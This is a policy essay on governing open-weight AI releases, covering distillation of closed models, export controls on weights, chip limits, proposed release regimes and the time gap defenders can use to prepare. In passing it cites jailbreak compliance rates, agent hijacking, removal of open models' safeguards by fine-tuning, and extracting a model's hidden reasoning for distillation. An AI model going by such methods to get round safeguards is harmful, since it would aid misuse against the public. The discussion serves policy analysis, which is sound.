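Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that frontier labs routinely use on their own models. Distilling an open-weight model is also uncontroversial when its licence allows it. At the other extreme, creating thousands of accounts under false identities is deceptive whatever the lab does with the model's answers.

Fortune (2026) describes the dispute as being over where standard industry practice begins. The hard cases fall between these extremes. A lab might openly pay for a closed model and train on its answers, which would break the provider's terms without deceiving anyone. It might train on a public dataset that happens to include another model's answers. Or it might ask Claude to write test problems for its own model, much as a software company would. Amodei and the signers of the July open letter both favoured targeted measures, so they disagree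 less about the principle than about how much of what Chinese labs do is unlawful.

After Kimi K3 came out, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* agrees with Bessent that open source doesn't excuse theft, but argues that the government should regulate "conduct, not code". The government could then punish a lab for fraud without banning a start-up in Ohio from using the lab's published model. But Chinese labs are largely beyond the reach of American courts, and any penalty would probably come after the model was published.

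Closed labs can act earlier against distillation. Anthropic says it looks for many accounts sending similar requests, checks the identities of students, researchers and start-ups more strictly, and is working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. It also says it shares technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies, though closer cooperation between competitors might need protection from antitrust law.

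Distillation is hard to detect because each request can look harmless by itself, and a large company testing Claude before buying it might also send thousands of similar ones. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully work, because a distiller can ask the model to reconstruct the reasoning behind a finished answer, as DeepSeek did with Claude. If a provider deliberately makes answers worse for suspected distillers, it will sometimes do the same to honest customers. Anthropic had to abandon a similar plan to secretly limit Fable 5 after customers complained.

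### Why export law doesn't cover published weights

American export rules generally leave out technology that anyone can already obtain, since a licence can't keep it from a particular buyer. BIS followed this principle in January 2025, when it created the first export control on model weights. The entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but not open-weight models. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose the amount of computing as a reasonable stand-in for a model's ability.

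A developer would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains that BIS would normally have approved exports to close allies and refused the rest. The control also covered closed models that foreign companies trained on American chips. But a developer that published its weights would have needed no licence, the same oddity as in China's draft catalogue. BIS had decided that the benefits of open models at the time outweighed their risks. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so a strong Chinese open release could have freed an American closed model from the control.

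The control never took effect in practice because BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the wider rule containing it. In August, White House adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The November 2026 rule formally removed the entry.

By then, the government had restricted closed models by other means. The June controls required a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5, and Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it suspended the model. Export law usually covers things that cross a border, but the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that letting a foreigner use a hosted model counts as releasing the technology to them.

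If Congress required a licence to publish weights, the law might face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, points out that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Joe Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Chips and large data centres are plausible chokepoints because relatively few companies supply them and officials can inspect those companies. Unpublished weights are another because a lab still holds them. But a licence requirement affects only people who would apply for a licence, so preventing a thief from copying a closed model and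 putting it online depends on the lab's security.

### How controls can encourage open release

A Chinese lab that loses access to American chips has more reason to buy Chinese ones, and its orders help pay for better designs. BIS tried to limit this in May 2025 by warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American rules. The warning may discourage companies outside China, but it is unlikely to deter Chinese labs that have their government's support. As Chinese chips improve, American controls will delay Chinese models less. How soon this happens depends partly on what chipmaking equipment China can still buy.

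Chip limits also give labs a reason to publish their models' weights. A lab needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and the November rule makes it harder for a Chinese lab to rent them abroad. If the lab publishes the weights, foreign companies can use their own chips to serve those customers. A data centre in Malaysia could apparently still run Kimi K3 for Malaysian businesses, because the rule depends on who receives the computing power, not who made the model.

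Publishing a model's weights can benefit a lab commercially even if it earns nothing from the weights themselves. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares the strategy to Huawei's in telecoms. Chinese companies give the weights away, sell related products, and benefit when customers come to depend on both.

American limits on closed models can have the same effect. After the Fable suspension, the Japanese lab Sakana advertised its own model as having top-level ability "without the risk of export controls", and Palantir encouraged customers to use open weights, according to Lawfare. French President Emmanuel Macron warned at a G7 lunch that American companies would suffer if their government could switch off models overnight.

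A chip limit could therefore make a capability openly available sooner, even though it slows the lab down. Suppose that without controls, a Chinese lab would finish a model in January and sell access to it for a year before publishing the weights. With controls, it finishes in June but can't serve enough customers, so it publishes the weights immediately. The public gets them seven months earlier than it would have without controls.

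This is only a possibility, and labs under the same controls have made different choices. Alibaba kept its top Qwen4 model closed, while Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba can sell access to its models through its large cloud business, and Moonshot has no such business.

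## What a steering strategy would have to do

Chip limits and action against distillation change what a lab can build, but the lab can still publish whatever it finishes. A strategy aimed at releases has to deal with rival labs, modified weights and copies that nobody can recall. This leads to seven requirements, and none of the main proposals meets all of them.

### Seven requirements

A strategy has to cover enough labs that people can't download a comparable model from someone else. It only needs to cover labs that could publish a model with the dangerous capability, which in late 2026 means perhaps ten companies, most of them Chinese. The last of them to join matters most, as the waiting-time illustration showed. The list of labs to cover also has to change as models improve, because a lab that is far behind in January may be near the frontier by June.

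The rules should apply to models with a dangerous capability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a known pathogen. Most open-weight models can't do that, so a rule against openness would mainly block harmless releases. NTIA, the American agency that advised against restricting open weights in 2024, also recommended that the government set criteria for which models need testing before publication. Officials can apply a limit on size or training compute more easily, but a small specialised model could be dangerous and still fall below it. The limit should also stay the same when a rival publishes a stronger model, unlike DeepSeek's levels.

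Testers have to examine an open model in the forms outsiders could give it by altering its weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that any good reason for the government to review closed models applies to open ones too. It discusses the objection that such reviews are pointless because people can sometimes remove an open model's safeguards in minutes. That objection applies only to tests run with the safeguards on, and testers can remove them first.

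The testers also need enough staff and the power to stop a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. Under it, CAISI couldn't block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI could finish 12 tests a year and received 20 models, developers could release the other eight without a completed test. A House draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

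People in one country have to be able to check whether a lab in another has complied. Open weights make part of this easy. Suppose a Chinese lab has its model tested and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. When the weights come out, American testers can confirm that it is the file that was tested and repeat the tests. Because this check happens after release, it could expose a breach but not prevent it.

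A steering strategy would have to give developers a reason to comply. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the race between labs as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. Only the lab that withholds a model loses users and attention, while everyone shares the benefit. The reward for complying, or the penalty for refusing, has to outweigh what the lab would gain by publishing.

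Researchers and ordinary users should keep as much access as possible. A lab can publish the weights of models below the limit as usual. Customers can use hosted versions of models above it, and researchers need some way to retrain those models and study their internals.

Lastly, a strategy has to plan for someone publishing the capability anyway. Training methods improve, new labs catch up, and a thief may copy a closed model's weights. Limits on release will probably delay publication rather than prevent it, so somebody has to use that time to prepare.

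### Tiered release

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose that a developer should open a model only as far as it can show is safe. They wrote the paper in July 2025 and posted it as a preprint in February 2026. They want government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to set risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and infrastructure. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to evidence.

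Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded the threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let approved researchers download it, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with health records. Others could use the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Özcan and colleagues say that a developer must not release a model at all if it can't release it safely. They accept that this might leave most of the world without access to some of the most capable models.

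The sandbox is much safer than the approved download, because a researcher who has the file can leak it to everyone, as happened with Meta's first Llama model within about a week. A leaked model could also harm anyone, whereas a leaked medical database mostly harms the people whose records it holds.

The thresholds don't exist yet, and neither does a way to make DeepSeek or Moonshot respect them. Özcan and colleagues hope that national institutes will agree on common standards, but note that the institutes have different priorities. Singapore's, for example, concentrates on applications. They illustrate the need for common standards with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic thought might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks in July 2025. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the scores don't show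 that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no shared test that could have settled whether it was.

The Centre for Future Generations, where all three authors work, has since proposed an incentive to comply. Its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* recommends that European governments, which buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, favour European open-weight developers where this makes them less dependent on foreign suppliers. Among equally capable products, governments would prefer one with a published safety evaluation. This could influence Mistral, which wants those contracts, more than Moonshot, which would have little chance of winning them. By the think tank's account, Mistral's models are 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese ones, so governments may have to accept a weaker product.

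### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

Antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that reduce competition, and AI labs worry that cooperating on safety could violate this law. An antitrust safe harbour is a law that protects companies from liability for specified kinds of cooperation. Lawfare has surveyed several ways to create one for AI safety. The leading American labs have asked Congress for one so that they can work together against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models.

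The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, would offer the safe harbour only to labs that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. The think tank believes that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are irregular and therefore hard to plan around.

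It gives security reasons for wanting them to switch. In a 2025 evaluation by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times as likely to be hijacked. Hijacking is a serious risk for a company that puts an agent in charge of its email. But the jailbreak figures are little help in judging the risk of deliberate misuse, because a criminal can also remove the safeguards from an American open-weight model.

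The trade gives labs a concrete reason to take part, but only if they want the American legal protection that the safe harbour offers. Moonshot and Z.ai could refuse it and carry on as before. The trade would mainly change which country's open models businesses use.

The schedule would also put a lab and its evaluator under pressure to pass the model on time, because customers will plan around the promised date. A workable version would have to let a lab miss a date without losing its legal protection, or publish an older model instead. The Manhattan Institute admits that few models may be suitable. A model has to be good enough to beat Chinese rivals and safe enough to publish, without giving away a lab's valuable secrets.

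An antitrust safe harbour could make a release norm easier to create, depending on how Congress wrote it. If five labs agreed not to publish models above a certain limit, they would be agreeing to restrict supply, which invites antitrust scrutiny. A law that protected these agreements would help the norm cover more labs, at least American ones. It would need narrow wording, because labs might also use it to keep free models from competing with their paid products.

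### Paying for safer American models

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the United States to make safer open-weight models a national priority. The main proposal is an advance market commitment, in which a buyer promises, before a product exists, to pay for it if someone makes it. The government would publish criteria for performance and safety, and pay only labs that delivered a model meeting them. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to be worth tens of billions of dollars.

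This would help developers that can't recover their training costs by hosting, and it could pay for protections that few customers would buy. As a condition of payment, the government could require that a model stay below a threshold for biological capability after testers had fine-tuned it on 300 million tokens of dangerous text. Labs would then have a large financial reason to filter their training data well. For cyber skill, where no known method can cleanly separate attack from defence, a strict criterion might result in no model qualifying and the money going unspent.

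Hedlin also proposes that government agencies prefer secure American open-weight models for work that benefits from customised or self-hosted software. A further proposal is that closed labs consider selling distillation rights, so that an American open-weight lab could legally train on the answers of the best closed models. This would probably improve the open-weight lab's models but also shorten the lag, giving defenders less time. Adding publishers has a similar effect. In the waiting-time illustration, a seventh lab would cut the average wait for an open model from 2 months to about 1.7.

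The plan might still help with labs outside the United States in two ways. American researchers could share new safeguards with Chinese labs, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. An inexpensive filter that doesn't hurt performance could spread without a treaty. Hedlin also argues that the US would be a more credible negotiator if it had frontier open-weight models of its own. China could reasonably suspect that a proposed limit affecting only Chinese models was meant to hold back its industry. The argument has some force, although American companies with valuable open models would also have a reason to lobby against limits.

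Congress is considering a much smaller measure, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to identify what keeps people from using American open models and to develop policies that help those models compete. The department would also assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries, including their safeguards and any help they give with weapons, and publish comparisons with American models. The bill passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 and went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026).

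The sponsor's summary of the bill includes no payments to developers and no safety condition for release. It defines a qualified open model by who developed and published it, so a dangerous American model would qualify and a harmless Chinese one wouldn't. Businesses and defenders could use the public assessments to learn what the leading Chinese models can do. The assessments would be more credible if they covered American models in the same way. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the bill a double standard in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making that criticism, but the bill does treat American and Chinese models differently.

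### A testing agreement between the United States and China

An agreement between China and the United States could cover nearly all the labs that matter. In a full version, each government would test its own labs' models against agreed limits before publication, and the other would check the published weights. China could attach the test to the automatic licence it has promised for open releases. The United States would probably need a new law.

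The talks so far are much more modest. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a series of talks. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government described the same channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to open up American technology to China while the United States was ahead (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

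On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. The day before that summit opened, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

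By then the talks had publicly produced a channel for reporting incidents and a plan to compare testing methods, but no limit on any release. Comparing methods could still be worthwhile, because if the United States and China fine-tune a model in the same way before testing it, each will be able to interpret the other's results. The incident channel might also let one government warn the other that a lab was about to publish a dangerous model, though neither has said it would use the channel that way.

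The obstacles are mostly political. The House draft that would fund CAISI also calls for coalitions on AI standards that expressly exclude China. A lab might refuse to stop at the limit if it suspected the other country's closed labs of secretly going past it. But even if the two governments don't trust each other, both have reason to fear a criminal with a capable model, whichever country the model came from.

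| Requirement | Tiered release | Safe-harbour trade | American investment | US-China testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers enough labs | Only those that adopt it | Only labs that want the protection | Only labs that want the money | Nearly all |
| Limits dangerous capability | Yes, but the thresholds don't exist yet | Depends on the evaluators | Possible, as a condition of payment | Nothing agreed |
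| Tests altered weights | Possible, if the institutes require it | Depends on the evaluators | Possible, as a condition of payment | Nothing agreed |
| Allows checks across borders | If national institutes cooperate | Yes, after publication | Yes, after publication | Yes, after publication |
| Gives a reason to comply | Weak without laws or contracts | Legal protection | Payment | The other side's restraint |
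| Preserves access | Sandboxes and approved downloads | More open models | More open models | Unchanged below the limit |
| Prepares for open capability | Extensive plans | Labs can share warnings | New safeguards to share | Incident alerts |

The proposals would work better together. The United States could pay only for models that pass the same test it asks China to adopt, which would give American labs a reason to comply and answer the charge of a double standard. But if the payments and scheduled releases came years before the test, they would produce more frontier open models without any new limit on them.

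### Treating the lag as time to prepare

Another approach needs no agreement from any lab. Closed models usually reach a capability first, and AISI estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills. Governments can treat each advance in a closed model as a warning that the same capability will probably be available in open-weight models within months, and start work on defences immediately. Any restraint by open-weight developers, even if temporary, would give governments more time to prepare.

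If that lag holds, open-weight models would match the April 2026 jumps in cyber capability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November. This range is only a planning estimate, because open models may not match those jumps on the usual schedule. A cautious government would plan for the early end of the range, since AISI found that the lag in cyber was shrinking.

Preparation then means giving defenders the closed model early and making sure they have enough people to fix the flaws it finds. Z.ai gave defenders early access before it published GLM-5.3. A House bill would require AI firms to give maintainers of open-source software access to advanced models that can find and fix flaws, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. Those maintainers have struggled to handle the many bug reports produced with AI, so a better tool for finding flaws could add to the problem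 unless it also writes good fixes.

Özcan and colleagues would add national systems for reporting incidents, exercises that simulate attacks with open-weight models, and closer oversight of laboratory equipment and materials. Petropoulos and colleagues call for stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. Governments could do all of this even if every attempt to influence releases failed.

### What six months would allow

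How much a delay helps depends on how long the defence takes to build. If that takes $T$ months and the open-weight model arrives $D$ months after the work starts, people are exposed to it without the full defence for

$$\max(0,\; T - D) \text{ months}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new closed model finds 1,200 serious flaws in widely used software and the maintainers can repair 150 a month, so the repairs take eight months. If an equally skilled open-weight model came out on the same day, attackers could use it against unrepaired software for all eight months. A six-month delay would let the maintainers repair 900 flaws before the weights were released and would cut the exposure to two months. With enough help to repair 300 a month, the maintainers would finish in four months, leaving users two months to install the updates before the release.

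The delay achieves this only if the work starts at once. If maintainers wait until the weights are public, the delay only postpones the attackers' eight months. Repairs can also help attackers, as the Firefox experiment showed, so people who don't install updates may be in more danger during the delay than before it. An old hospital device that no longer gets updates would gain very little from a six-month delay or even a six-year one.

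Some of the benefit would last, because once maintainers have fixed the old flaws, they can check new code with the model before shipping it, and an attacker who later uses the same model will find fewer flaws. But the next, stronger model will find flaws that this one missed, and maintainers will have to start again with whatever lag there is then.

Suppose that adequate defences in biology take five years. A six-month delay then cuts the exposure from 60 months to 54, a reduction of a tenth, compared with three quarters in the first software example. Each month of exposure could also be far more harmful than in software.

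In six months, companies that already screen DNA orders could update their lists of dangerous sequences, health agencies could buy protective equipment, and governments could begin drafting laws to make screening compulsory. Those laws probably wouldn't be in force by then in every country where an attacker might place an order.

Making a vaccine wouldn't be enough either. Covid vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but it still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence for regulators to approve the first widely used ones, and most of the world waited longer for doses. The developers also knew which virus they were fighting. A software company can run a new model on its own code and find many of the flaws an attacker would find. A health agency that asked the same model about pathogens would get a long list of possibilities, and it couldn't know which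 one an attacker would choose or vaccinate everyone against all of them.

Delay alone is therefore a poor strategy for biology. Developers would have to keep dangerous biological knowledge out of open weights for years, by filtering training data and withholding models that fail the tests, while governments built defences that work against many pathogens. The Centre for Future Generations suggests also controlling dangerous specialised datasets, which are often harder to obtain than the models. These controls would complement filtering, because someone attacking a filtered model needs such data to restore the knowledge, but they would do little to limit cyber skill.

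### The case for promotion and preparedness alone

Many people think governments should give up on restricting releases, promote the models they prefer and prepare for misuse. Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that getting text from a model is easier than the other steps in making a biological or chemical weapon. An attacker also needs practical expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, and has to get past DNA screening and other checks. Foreign open models will stay available even if the United States restricts its own developers. Public money and political effort would then do more good if they went toward those physical checks.

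R Street Institute's *Model Panic* adds that fear of open models gives China an advantage. It points to GLM-5.2, which came within one percentage point of the leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Brookings makes a similar point about bans on Chinese models, arguing that people around the world will use the best models they can get from any country, so American companies should build better ones.

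This answer avoids the two requirements that are hardest to meet. A government can buy protective equipment, fund software repairs or pay for an American open-weight model without covering Chinese labs or checking what they do. Developers will readily accept money or customers, and researchers and ordinary users keep all their access. It also meets the last requirement better than most plans for restriction do, if governments actually spend the money. Promotion is by far the easier half to win support for, because companies profit from it, while nobody earns much from preventing an attack.

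This answer sets no limit on dangerous capability, so developers could publish a model that greatly helped amateurs make a pathogen, and everyone would rely on the physical checkpoints. The novice trial gives some support for relying on them today. But better models could supply some of the expertise that novices lack, and DNA screening has to work at every supplier. The answer also leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions.

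The sceptics' argument is strong when a comparable open-weight model already exists, and much weaker when a lab is about to publish a dangerous capability for the first time. To tell these situations apart, someone has to test the models with their safeguards removed. Governments that rely on preparedness need the same tests, even if they never block a release, because they must know which capabilities are coming and roughly when.
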